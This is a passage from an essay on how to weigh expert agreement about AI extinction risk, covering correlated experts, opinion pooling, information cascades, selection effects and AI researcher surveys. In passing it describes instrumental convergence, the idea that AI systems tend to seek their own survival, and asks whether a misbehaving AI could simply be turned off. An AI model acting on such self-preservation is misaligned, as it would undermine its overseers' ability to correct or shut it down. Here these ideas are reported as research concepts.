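| Chad always copies Beth | 83% |
| Chad sometimes copies Beth | between 83% and 96% |
| They work independently | 96% |
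| They are good at different things and rarely make the same mistakes | between 96% and 100% |

The 96% comes from comparing the chance that both are right, 25 in 36, with the chance that both are wrong, 1 in 36. People with different strengths do even better because they are rarely wrong at the same time. So if an alignment researcher and a security specialist independently reach the same conclusion about what an AI system did, their agreement should move a listener more than agreement between two people from the same team.

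Much of the agreement about AI probably arose through persuasion, and Barnett gives an example of this too. Beth thinks of an argument and Chad finds it convincing. How much his agreement adds depends on how much more likely he was to be convinced if the argument was good than if it was bad. It adds almost nothing if Beth is so charismatic that she would have convinced him either way, but a good deal if he often rejects her arguments, and mostly the bad ones. The same test applies to someone who came to fear AI after reading Yudkowsky and to someone who stopped fearing it after reading Marcus.

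### Circles in which everyone agrees

Suppose you and a friend come to different conclusions. Adam Elga, another philosopher, thinks you should give your friend's view as much weight as your own if, before thinking the question through, you would have expected the two of you to be equally likely to be right in a disagreement. He calls such a friend your *peer*. In a case like arithmetic this is plainly sensible, and if 99 peers have independently reached a different answer from yours, you should abandon yours.

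Elga argues that the rule doesn't require people to give up their opinions on almost everything controversial, because they rarely regard the intelligent people who disagree with them as peers. His example is Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether humans have souls, whether rights are central to ethics, and whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too.

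Elga argues that Ann can't treat all of these questions as a single large disagreement and ask whether Beth is her peer on that, because if she set aside her views on all of them, she would have nothing left with which to judge Beth. But when two people share most of their outlook and differ on only a few points, he expects them to move their opinions much closer together.

People's views on extinction from AI are connected to their views on other questions in the same way. A researcher who thinks AI will soon improve itself will doubt the judgement of anyone who thinks language models are close to their limits. Marcus, in turn, has little faith in the judgement of industry researchers outside their speciality. Both sides can truthfully say that nearly everyone whose judgement they trust on this subject agrees with them. A listener should expect to hear this whether the risk is high or low,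 so it is very weak evidence about the risk.

Nguyen calls the mistake of treating such agreement as confirmation *bootstrapped corroboration*. He borrows an example from Wittgenstein, in which someone reads several copies of the same newspaper and becomes more confident in the headline with each copy. In his other example, a man who believes in the Paleo diet gathers a group of people whom he trusts because they believe in it too. Each may have reached that belief independently, but he chose them for it, so he should be much less impressed that they all agree.

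Nguyen agrees with Coady and Lackey about followers who choose their experts well. Most scientists accept climate change without having analysed the data, but he thinks their numbers still matter because, unlike the Paleo enthusiast, they have good reasons for trusting the specialists they follow.

Suppose Clara, who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1%, follows ten commentators because they find the idea far-fetched. When all ten dismiss a new warning, she should keep her estimate at 0.1%. She may still learn something from their reasons, since she didn't know those in advance.

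How easily someone in Clara's position can correct the mistake depends on why she hasn't heard the other side. In what Nguyen calls an *epistemic bubble*, people haven't heard other views, and hearing them may be enough to correct the mistake. In an *echo chamber*, members have also learned to distrust outsiders, so an outsider's argument may only confirm their suspicions. People who assume that anyone paid by an AI company is advertising, or that anyone who doubts the danger hasn't understood it, have a reason to ignore whatever the other side says.

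### How rational people can copy each other into error

A group can agree on something false even if every member reasons perfectly. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explain that this can happen through an *informational cascade*, in which people do best to follow those who went before them, whatever their own evidence suggests. For example, a journal referee who learns that two other journals have rejected a paper may reasonably reject it too, despite rather liking it.

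The economists Anderson and Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997) by having people draw from an urn. The Noisy Channel (2010), a blog, describes a classroom version. The urn holds three marbles, and is equally likely to contain two red and one blue or two blue and one red. People take turns drawing a marble, looking at it in private, putting it back and telling the room which colour they think is in the majority. In the run below, anyone who thinks the two colours are equally likely to be in the majority tosses a coin.

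1. The first speaker draws red. A red marble is twice as likely if most of the marbles are red, so the odds are 2 and the speaker says red.
2. The second speaker also draws red. The odds are now 4, and the speaker says red. After drawing a blue marble, this speaker would have had odds of 1 and tossed a coin.
3. The third speaker draws blue. The first answer has a Bayes factor of 2. The second has a factor of only 1.25, because it might have come from a coin toss. The blue marble has a factor of 0.5. Multiplying the three gives odds of 1.25, or 56%, so the third speaker says red.
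4. The fourth speaker learns nothing from the third, who would have said red after drawing either colour. This leaves the fourth speaker where the third one was, also bound to say red, and so is everyone who follows.

A listener who hears a hundred people in a row say red should have odds of 2 × 1.25, or 2.5, a probability of only 71%. The last 98 speakers added no information, although each had seen a marble.

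Bikhchandani and colleagues worked out how often such a group ends up right. If *p* is the chance that one person's evidence points the right way, then in a long enough line of speakers:

chance that the group settles on the right answer = p(1 + p) ÷ 2(1 − p + p²)

In the marble example, *p* is two thirds and the result is again 71%. The first speaker alone is right 67% of the time, so a large crowd is only slightly more accurate than one person.

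But cascades are fragile. Suppose the hundredth speaker shows everyone a blue marble. That halves the odds from 2.5 to 1.25. If the next speaker also draws blue, the odds fall to 0.625 and that speaker says blue. One visible marble is enough to make people use their own evidence again, even after a hundred identical answers. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that people eventually settle on the right answer when everyone can see the evidence of those before them.

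Giving exact probabilities would also prevent the cascade. The third speaker would say 56% after drawing blue and 83% after drawing red, so the fourth could tell which color the third had drawn. Later speakers learn much less from a researcher who just posts that a colleague is right or a professor who calls the danger a fantasy.

Anderson and Holt paid people for correct guesses, and cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made a cascade rational. Later experiments cast doubt on rational updating as the explanation. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the simple rule of following one's own evidence explained their results much better. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, repeated the experiment with 227 people and found that fewer than 10% could make the necessary deductions.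 If speakers rely on their own evidence more than the theory predicts, a long run of agreement supports more confidence than the 71% in the example.

### Worried researchers and sceptical critics

The posts of September 2026 came one after another in public, as in the urn experiment. But Coxon's post can't be why Hinton and Christiano worry, since both had given high estimates by 2024. The post may have led people to speak up without changing what they believed. They could still have influenced each other earlier, and to find out, a listener would have to ask each of them how they first came to worry.

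Several of these posts also described what other people think. Coxon, Wang and Turner all said that many of their colleagues were worried, and some of those colleagues may be the same people. Together the three posts make it very likely that the worry is widespread, but they shouldn't count as three separate assessments of the danger. According to Marks, senior staff tend to worry more. If junior staff worry because they trust their senior colleagues, their agreement is some evidence that the senior staff have good judgement, but there is a limit to how much it can add, as there was when Ben followed Ana.

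The sceptics seem to have reached their views by more varied routes. Marcus asks how a hostile AI would kill everyone, Dinaburg looks at past security incidents, and Newport looks at the limits of agents built on language models. If these lines of thought are separate, they deserve more weight than three people repeating Marcus's argument would. But they support different claims, so a listener can't multiply their Bayes factors as if all three had said that extinction is very unlikely. Someone could accept Dinaburg's verdict on past incidents and still think future systems are very dangerous.

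A listener can put more trust in points on which opponents agree. Marcus has no wish to help Coxon's case, but he accepts Coxon as a witness to what people at the two companies think. Newport is sceptical about extinction and still wants the laboratories to stop building unsupervised agents with hacking tools. Nobody could have assumed he would take that position, so it is stronger evidence that such agents are dangerous than another worried post from a laboratory would be.

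## How many independent opinions a group of experts is worth

Nine experts who tend to make the same mistakes are worth fewer than nine independent experts, and statisticians have a formula for how many fewer.

### A formula for correlated experts

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, state the result for *n* experts whose errors all have the same correlation *r*:

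equivalent number of independent experts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If *r* is 0, knowing one expert's error doesn't help you predict another's, and *n* experts count as *n* independent opinions. If *r* is 1, the experts are always wrong by the same amount in the same direction, so they count as one.

The formula assumes that the experts all estimate the same quantity, are equally accurate, and have errors that are equally correlated between every pair. It also assumes that their errors are not biased high or low overall and follow a joint normal distribution, the bell curve extended to several people.

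To derive the formula, let *v* be the variance of one expert's error, meaning its average squared size. The average of *k* independent experts' estimates has an error variance of v/k. For *n* correlated experts, the variance is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting these equal and solving for *k* gives the formula.

For nine experts and a correlation of 0.6, the answer is 9/5.8, or about 1.6.

| Correlation between errors | Nine experts are worth | A thousand experts are worth | No group is worth more than |
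|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The limit in the last column is 1/r. It exists because each expert's error has a part that everyone shares and a part of their own. Averaging more experts shrinks the individual parts toward zero but leaves the shared part unchanged. With a correlation of 0.6, the shared part makes up 60% of the variance in each expert's error.

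How much another expert adds therefore depends heavily on how correlated their errors are with the group's. Eight experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are worth 1.54 independent ones, and a ninth of the same kind raises that only to 1.55. An equally accurate outsider whose errors were uncorrelated with theirs would raise it to 2.54.

Clemen and Winkler's model suits estimates of a quantity, such as a price or a date, whereas whether AI will kill everyone is a yes-or-no question, to which people give probabilities. Their formula is still a rough guide for extinction, because Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, found that dependent experts who give probabilities are also worth a smaller number of independent ones, though sometimes one can only put bounds on that number.

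### Juries that all see the same evidence

Yes-or-no verdicts have a similar limit. According to Condorcet's classical jury theorem, a majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right if each juror is right more often than not and their votes are independent once the truth is fixed.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that real jurors don't vote independently in this sense, because they all sit through the same trial. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, adding jurors won't help, because they will all see the same misleading evidence.

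In Dietrich and List's jury model, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence. Each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence as an ideal observer would, and jurors misread it independently of each other. Say each juror reads it correctly 70% of the time, and the evidence would mislead even an ideal observer 20% of the time. A single juror then reaches the right verdict 62% of the time, either by reading good evidence correctly (0.7 × 0.8) or by misreading misleading evidence (0.3 × 0.2). A majority of nine jurors is right 74% of the time. A majority of a thousand is right 80% of the time, and no jury can do better, because adding jurors only brings the verdict closer to the ideal interpretation of the evidence.

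They think many expert panels are in the same position. A thousand researchers who have read the same published tests of AI models can show a listener how best to interpret those tests, which is valuable to someone who can't judge for themselves. But if today's models are a poor guide to future ones, the tests may mislead all thousand. The same applies to a thousand sceptics reassured by the same tests.

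The limit rises only when someone brings new evidence, as a researcher who has worked with an unreleased model may be able to do. Adding another expert who has read only the published tests doesn't raise it.

### Two experts and three answers

Whether experts bring new evidence or read the same evidence can greatly change the combined estimate. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) distinguishes combining opinions to add another independent expert's information from combining them to find a consensus among people who interpret the same evidence differently. Lohn imagines two experts who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% and 20%.

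If the two experts have independent evidence and both started from a prior of 50%, their estimates of 15% and 20% combine to about 4.2%. The probabilities they give to catastrophe multiply to 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, those they give to no catastrophe multiply to 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and 0.03/(0.03 + 0.68) is about 0.042. The calculation that turned Ana and Ben's two estimates of 20% into 6% also implicitly assumed a 50% prior. Because both experts' estimates are below 50%, this method treats them as evidence against catastrophe, with a Bayes factor of about 0.18 for the 15% estimate and 0.25 for the 20% estimate.

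**If both experts have the same evidence, the combined probability is about 17%.** *Logarithmic pooling* takes the square root of each product. The square root of 0.03 is 0.173 and that of 0.68 is 0.825, so the combined probability is 0.173/(0.173 + 0.825), or 17%. This is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the experts' odds. The result lies between the experts' estimates of 15% and 20% because neither expert adds evidence to the other's. Lohn first discounts both experts for limited reliability, but that doesn't change the 17%.

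**If the experts have independent evidence and a shared prior of 5%, the combined probability is about 46%.** Lohn doesn't make this calculation, but it uses the same shared-prior rule that gave 54% for Ana and Ben. Moving from 5% to 15% requires a Bayes factor of 3.35, and moving to 20% requires 4.75. Multiplying both factors by the prior odds of 1/19 gives odds of 0.84, or about 46%.

The experts say the same thing in all three cases. The 4% figure would fit experts who started out undecided and found reasons for reassurance, but it would badly misrepresent those who started at 5% and became more worried as they learned more.

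Most real cases lie between fully separate and fully shared evidence. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, offer a way to deal with them. In their model, each of *k* similar experts gets a weight of 1/(1 + (k − 1)r), where *r* is now the correlation between what the experts know. The weights add up to the equivalent number of experts in Clemen and Winkler's formula. A simplified version of the method raises each expert's Bayes factor to the power of that weight before multiplying. For Lohn's two experts, it gives these results:

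| Correlation | Independent experts they are worth | Combined, if both started at 50% | Combined, if both started at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4% | 46% |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 8% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 12% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 17% | 17% |

When the experts share all their evidence, their prior makes no difference, but the less their evidence overlaps, the more a listener needs to know that prior.

### Belief and Plausibility

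Lohn also objects that a single p(doom) figure doesn't show how much the expert doesn't know. For example, you might have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, so your *Belief* in rolling a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6. The *Plausibility* of a star is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it from 1. Two sides are blank, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

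This makes the estimates of Lohn's two experts harder to interpret. Their estimates of 15% and 20% combine to 4% only if the remaining 85% and 80% reflect evidence against catastrophe. If they reflect only ignorance, the combined Belief in catastrophe rises to 32% and its Plausibility is 100%.

The brief also mentions a study in which a group of sceptics put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. The sceptics would then think they had a lot of evidence against it, while the concerned group would think very little was known. Lohn recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side, as well as asking for a probability.

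That advice is useful even for someone who prefers ordinary probability, because the answers help show where an expert started and what moved them. But Belief and Plausibility don't remove the problem of shared evidence. Lohn's main rules for combining them also assume the experts are independent, and he concedes that different rules can produce "strange and varied outcomes".

### Pushing a group's average towards 0 or 1

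Forecasting researchers often deal with private evidence by *extremising*, which means moving a group's average closer to 0 or 1. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, convert the average to odds and raise it to a power *a*:

extremised odds = (odds of the average forecast)ᵃ

With *a* at 2.5, an average of 60% becomes 73%.

One of their two reasons is that errors near the ends of the scale pull the group's average towards 50%, because someone who should say 99% can err upwards by only one point but downwards by many. The other is that sensible forecasters give less extreme probabilities because they know they are missing information. If several people each say 60% based on different evidence, someone who had all the evidence could be much more confident.

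The method works well on the kind of question it was designed for. Baron and colleagues tested it on 80 questions about international events from a forecasting tournament with almost 2,000 participants. The best value of *a* for averages was 2.43 among people who rated themselves as relatively expert on a question and 3.08 among the rest. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a formula that also has a single adjustable number, using data from more than 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events. It beat several widely used ways of combining forecasts.

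One way extremising could go wrong on AI extinction risk is that the usual formula pushes forecasts away from 50% rather than away from the prior. Lichtendahl and colleagues give the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. There, a forecast of 40% is more extreme than one of 30%, although it is closer to 50%. If Lohn's two experts both started at 5%, the formula would take their average of 17.5% down to about 2%, which is lower than where they started even though both have become more worried.

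The other danger is shared information. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 100%, all equally likely. Two experts each see one toss land heads and raise their probability of heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 2/3. If they saw different tosses, a listener should go up to 3/4. If they saw the same toss, the listener should stay at 2/3, and extremising would be a mistake.

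Sometimes the right answer is even closer to the prior than the average is. Lichtendahl and colleagues have an example that also works with the coin. Suppose Ana and Ben each see two tosses, one of them shared. Ana sees two heads and says 3/4, while Ben sees one head and one tail and says 1/2. Both of Ana's tosses were heads, so the shared toss must have been heads and Ben's private one tails. That makes two heads in three tosses, so the right answer is 3/5, or 60%. The average of their forecasts is higher, at 62.5%, because it counts the shared head twice.

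Real forecasters show the same pattern. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremising, because each member already uses nearly everything the team knows. Researchers who follow the same reports on AI may be more like such a team than like strangers who have each read a different newspaper.

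In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll propose asking people for their own estimate and for a guess at the average of everyone else's. People's guesses about others rely on what they think everyone knows, so the gap between the two answers shows whether their private information points to a higher or lower estimate. In several studies, the resulting method, called *pivoting*, could significantly outperform the simple average. If a group of researchers put the risk of extinction from AI at 20% on average but expected the others to say 10%, their private evidence would point to a higher risk, and a listener might reasonably go above 20%. If they expected the others to say 20% too, the listener would not have this reason to go higher.

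### What could bound the correlation

Nobody has measured *r* for opinions on AI extinction. Measuring it directly would require knowing how wrong each expert was on many similar questions, which we can't know because human extinction can happen only once.

You also can't tell how independent the experts are from how closely they agree. If each expert's error has variance *v* and any two experts' errors have correlation *r*, the expected variance of the estimates within the group is *v*(1 − *r*). Nine experts may all say 10% because their errors are small or because they are all making the same large error.

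Mathematics alone only loosely limits how many experts a group is worth. The correlation can't be above 1, so the group is worth at least one expert. A correlation even slightly below 0, which would mean that the experts' errors tended to cancel out, could make a large group worth far more experts than it has members. But Lichtendahl and colleagues consider negative correlations rare in practice, and without one the group is worth no more experts than it has members.

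Other fields suggest that the correlation could be high. Broomell and Budescu describe thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its annual page sales from the same five pieces of information. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Broomell and Budescu also cite studies that found correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. If *r* were 0.60 or higher for AI extinction, no group would be worth more than 1.7 independent experts. But the *Time* figure is the correlation between forecasts, and the formula needs the correlation between errors. Two excellent forecasters will tend to agree because they are both right, even if their errors are unrelated.

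In Broomell and Budescu's model, correlations rise when experts rely on closely related pieces of information and give those pieces similar weight. A listener could therefore ask each researcher which three or four facts or arguments most affected their estimate. If nearly everyone names the same ones, *r* is probably high.

Researchers could also score the same people on AI questions that get answered, such as when a model will first complete a given task. Mowshowitz remarks that even people who expected fast progress underestimated its speed, which suggests that errors on such questions are positively correlated. The correlation could still be different for extinction, because extinction also depends on whether people can control the systems they build.

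Sceptics and the concerned give estimates that differ by a factor of 250, so they can't all be making the same error. The correlation across the whole field must therefore be below 1, but within either camp it could still be close to 1.

A listener who has no measurement of the correlation between the researchers' evidence can try several values. Suppose nine researchers have each raised their probability of extinction from 5% to 20%. If their evidence were independent, the listener should be 99.998% sure of extinction. A correlation of 0.3 lowers this to 76%, one of 0.6 to 37%, and one of 0.9 to 23%. With a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of further researchers making the same update could raise the listener's probability no higher than 41%.

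## How selection produces agreement

Which experts a listener hears from often depends on what those experts concluded, though the calculations so far have assumed that it doesn't. Someone who decides that AI poses little danger is unlikely to make a career of studying it, and reporters looking for a warning will not call them. A *selection effect* is a pattern in a group's opinions that comes from who joined, answered or spoke, and not from the facts. It can make a group unanimous even if its members have never met, have read different things and have all reasoned well, so a listener who checks only for copying and shared evidence will miss it.

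### A field that only worried people join

Suppose 1,000 people each look into the risk from AI on their own. If AI is going to kill everyone, what they find leads 300 of them to put the risk above 10%. If it isn't, 100 of them still end up above 10%. Those above 10% go to work on AI safety, and the rest go back to what they were doing.

A listener now asks people in the field whether the risk is above 10%. They all say yes, as they would have done in either case:

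Bayes factor = chance that a member says yes if AI is going to kill everyone ÷ chance that a member says yes if it isn't = 100% ÷ 100% = 1

A listener who starts at 5% should stay at 5%, whether they ask one member or all of them. If the listener had instead picked one of the original 1,000 at random, and that person had put the risk above 10%, the Bayes factor would have been 30/10, or 3, and the listener should have moved to about 14%. The listener should update only in the second case because a random pick could have found someone who disagreed, even though both people may have reached their opinion in the same way.

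The evidence is the number of people who joined, which is 300 in one case and 100 in the other. A listener who knew that 300 out of 1,000 had joined would have good reason to worry, but nobody counts the people who read about the danger, found it unconvincing and didn't join.

Selection is rarely this strict. Suppose instead that people who put the risk above 10% are ten times as likely to join the field as everyone else. If AI is going to kill everyone, about 81% of the field will put the risk above 10%, compared with about 53% if it isn't. Hearing that a randomly chosen member is worried then gives a Bayes factor of about 1.5, which raises the listener's probability of extinction from 5% to 7.5%.

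A member who isn't worried tells the listener more. Finding one has a Bayes factor of 0.40, which lowers the listener's estimate from 5% to about 2%. Finding an unworried person in the original 1,000 has a factor of only 0.78, which lowers it to about 4%. Dissent therefore counts for more in a field that attracts people who agree. Likewise, Clara shouldn't update when the ten commentators she follows for their scepticism all dismiss a warning, but she should take notice if one of them starts to worry.

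A 10% threshold for joining guarantees that every member's estimate is above 10%, but it doesn't determine whether that estimate is 15% or 60%. If people who joined at 15% now say 40%, they may have learned something since, provided that those whose estimates fell haven't left.

### Who enters the field

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The organisers described their guests as leaders and key thinkers in the field. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the lowest was 5%.

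People who put the risk at 0.1% seldom devote their careers to it, so a listener should expect high estimates from this group even if the danger is small. The organisers warned that their respondents probably leaned towards people who already thought the risks deserved dedicated work. The question also covered outcomes other than extinction. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and others disagreed about what disempowerment would mean.

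In a comment on the results, one critic objected that the process worked as an echo chamber. The organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by some of that group's most central figures, polled them, and then presented the results as the views of leaders in the field. The critic guessed that the guests represented perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The objection was mainly about priorities. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort put into preventing people from using AI to seize power, a cause that several widely read memos had promoted.

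An organiser replied that it was fair to call the group selected, since the event was about existential risk, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic implied. Soon after the memos went online, the organisers had ranked them by the guests' votes, and some they had initially highlighted ranked low. The organiser didn't have full data but thought many guests had probably answered before reading much, and said the answers showed a wide range of views.

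If the organiser is right about the timing, the memos can't explain much of the agreement. But that addresses only whether the guests influenced each other, and the choice of guests would have affected the agreement even if nobody had read the memos. Another commenter named several camps that were poorly represented, including academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI, and suggested judging such an event by whether it invites each camp's sharpest critics of the consensus. This suggestion fits the calculation above, in which a dissenting member was worth more than another worried one.

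Selection can also work in the opposite direction. People who expect AI to kill everyone may refuse to help build it, which would leave those who work in the industry less worried than the people who considered joining it. A listener therefore can't correct for selection by treating AI engineers as a neutral group.

### Surveys that ask different people different questions

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, invites everyone it can reach who has published at leading AI venues to take its survey, rather than relying on a guest list. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. AI Impacts asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in several versions of the question, and the median answer was 5% in most versions and 10% in one. So the lowest answer at the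 summit matched the typical answer among AI researchers in general. According to DailyAI, between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on the question, gave a probability of at least 10%.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 and published the results in 2026. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports that over half of the 1,580 respondents saw at least a 10% chance of such an outcome, and that 72% wanted AI safety research to get more priority. Since the 2023 answers had already reached 51% on one question, "over half" may not be much of an increase.

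A University College London (UCL) survey, covered in *Nature*'s daily briefing, appears to have found the opposite. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from researchers who had posted papers on AI to a preprint server. The survey asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for a probability. Only 3.4% named existential risk and another 4.0% named the problem of aligning or controlling AI, while 10.6% named malicious use and 8.8% misinformation.

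In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not", which claims more than the survey responses support. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction some day may still worry most about fake videos that are fooling people now. Many who gave AI Impacts a figure of 10% could have named misinformation if the UCL team had asked them. The 3.4% does show that extinction isn't at the front of most AI researchers' minds, which a listener might never guess from the headlines.

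O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain they are. The choice of question can also reflect the interests of whoever writes it, and O'Donovan and colleagues point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. But asking researchers for one worry also hides information, because it doesn't distinguish someone who thinks extinction is impossible from someone who thinks it is the second most important problem in the world.

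The Forecasting Research Institute asks a different question of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is made up of computer scientists, economists and technologists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In the panel's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability of this by 2100 as 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. These figures should be higher than the same experts' figures for extinction within five years, because the question also counts much smaller disasters. But it leaves out a takeover that people survive, which the summit's organisers and AI Impacts both include.

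| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, February 2026 | 59 guests | extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | median 25%, mean 34% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors at AI venues | extinction or similar disempowerment | median 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | extinction or similar disempowerment | over half gave at least 10% |
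| LEAP, May–June 2026 | experts from several fields | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 | median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |
| UCL, June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI preprints | the one thing that worries them most | 3.4% named existential risk |

The dates of the surveys also matter. The UCL team ran its survey before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering (Tech Brew, 2025). AI Impacts probably collected most of its 2024 answers before then too. Some newer surveys do not ask about extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes one in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Newport holds a similar view about policy without expecting extinction.

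Selection explains only part of the gap between 25% at the summit and 5% among conference authors. The two groups answered nearly the same question, but the summit's organisers set a deadline of 2100 and asked more than two years later, after a period of fast progress. Still, a fivefold gap between groups who follow the same field is hard to explain by those differences alone.

### Who answers

Even when a survey invites a neutral list of researchers, who chooses to reply may skew the answers. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. Suppose 40% of those participants gave extinction at least a 10% chance. They would make up 6% of everyone contacted. If everyone who didn't reply holds the same view, the true share is 91%, and if none of them do, it is 6%. The survey can't narrow that range without some assumption about the people who didn't reply.

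In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Christiano considered what would happen if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the others. If *s* is the share of respondents who are worried, and *k* is how many times likelier the worried are to reply, then:

true share of worried researchers = s ÷ (s + k(1 − s))

With *s* at 40% and *k* at 3, the true share is 18%, which Christiano rounded to 20%. With *k* still at 3, half of the respondents in 2024 would correspond to a quarter of all researchers. Even after that large correction, a sizeable minority of the people who publish on AI would think that it could plausibly end in catastrophe.

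Some researchers do decline surveys because of their opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part after reading the questions because he objected to their framing. In *FAQ*, a defence of the AI Impacts method, Grace knows of a few such cases but doubts there are many. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people to respond, and about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. If questions about extinction put sceptics off, more of them should have quit when they reached those questions.

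Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought only a little or very little about "smarter-than-human machines". Their median was also 5%. Worry about extinction can hardly have drawn them to the survey, so the most worried researchers don't account for that median.

People who remember the topic coming up in conversation a few times are less likely to have joined the survey out of worry, but they are also less likely to know much about the topic. Grace accepts that the answers are rough estimates and thinks they matter mainly because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. The people at the summit have thought about the danger for far longer, but selection has had far more opportunity to shape that group.

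The UCL survey has a lower response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey, while Grace gives 4%, which matches the 4,260 responses analysed out of 99,516 invitations. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment and assume some self-selection, but it isn't obvious which way that would push the result. People tired of hearing about extinction might have been more likely to respond because they could name a different concern, but people frightened of extinction might also have been more likely to respond.

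Non-response can also understate concern. In 2023, AI Impacts found that researchers who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia were less likely to reply than average, and those who did reply had higher median estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment. Women were also less likely to reply, and those who did tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad.

### Whether knowledge causes worry

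If the people who know most about the danger worry most, a listener might take this as evidence that the worry is justified. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found this pattern in a survey of 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited. One idea it asked about was *instrumental convergence*, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Only 21% of the experts knew it well or fairly well, and the less familiar they were with it, the more likely they were to say that the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated.

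Another idea was *scalable oversight*, meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among experts who knew it well, 15% thought we could always just turn off an AI that misbehaved, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, which would mean that people begin to worry once they learn the arguments and find them convincing. But the same figures would appear if people who already worried learned the vocabulary, while people who thought the subject was silly stopped reading before they had learned it. This second process would produce the same pattern whether or not the danger was real. The pattern is therefore evidence of danger only if knowledge also persuades people, and persuades them more often when the danger is real.

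The correlation is also weak. For instrumental convergence it is −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variance in people's answers. About ten respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them recruited by Field from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the study. They knew the terms and were far more worried than the others, as you would expect of people chosen for a safety fellowship. Even a few such people can strengthen a correlation in a sample of this size.

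Field's survey included an experiment that could in principle have separated the two readings. The software randomly gave each person one of four short texts, then asked about their beliefs again. Three of the texts, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough for Field to show that the texts had an effect.

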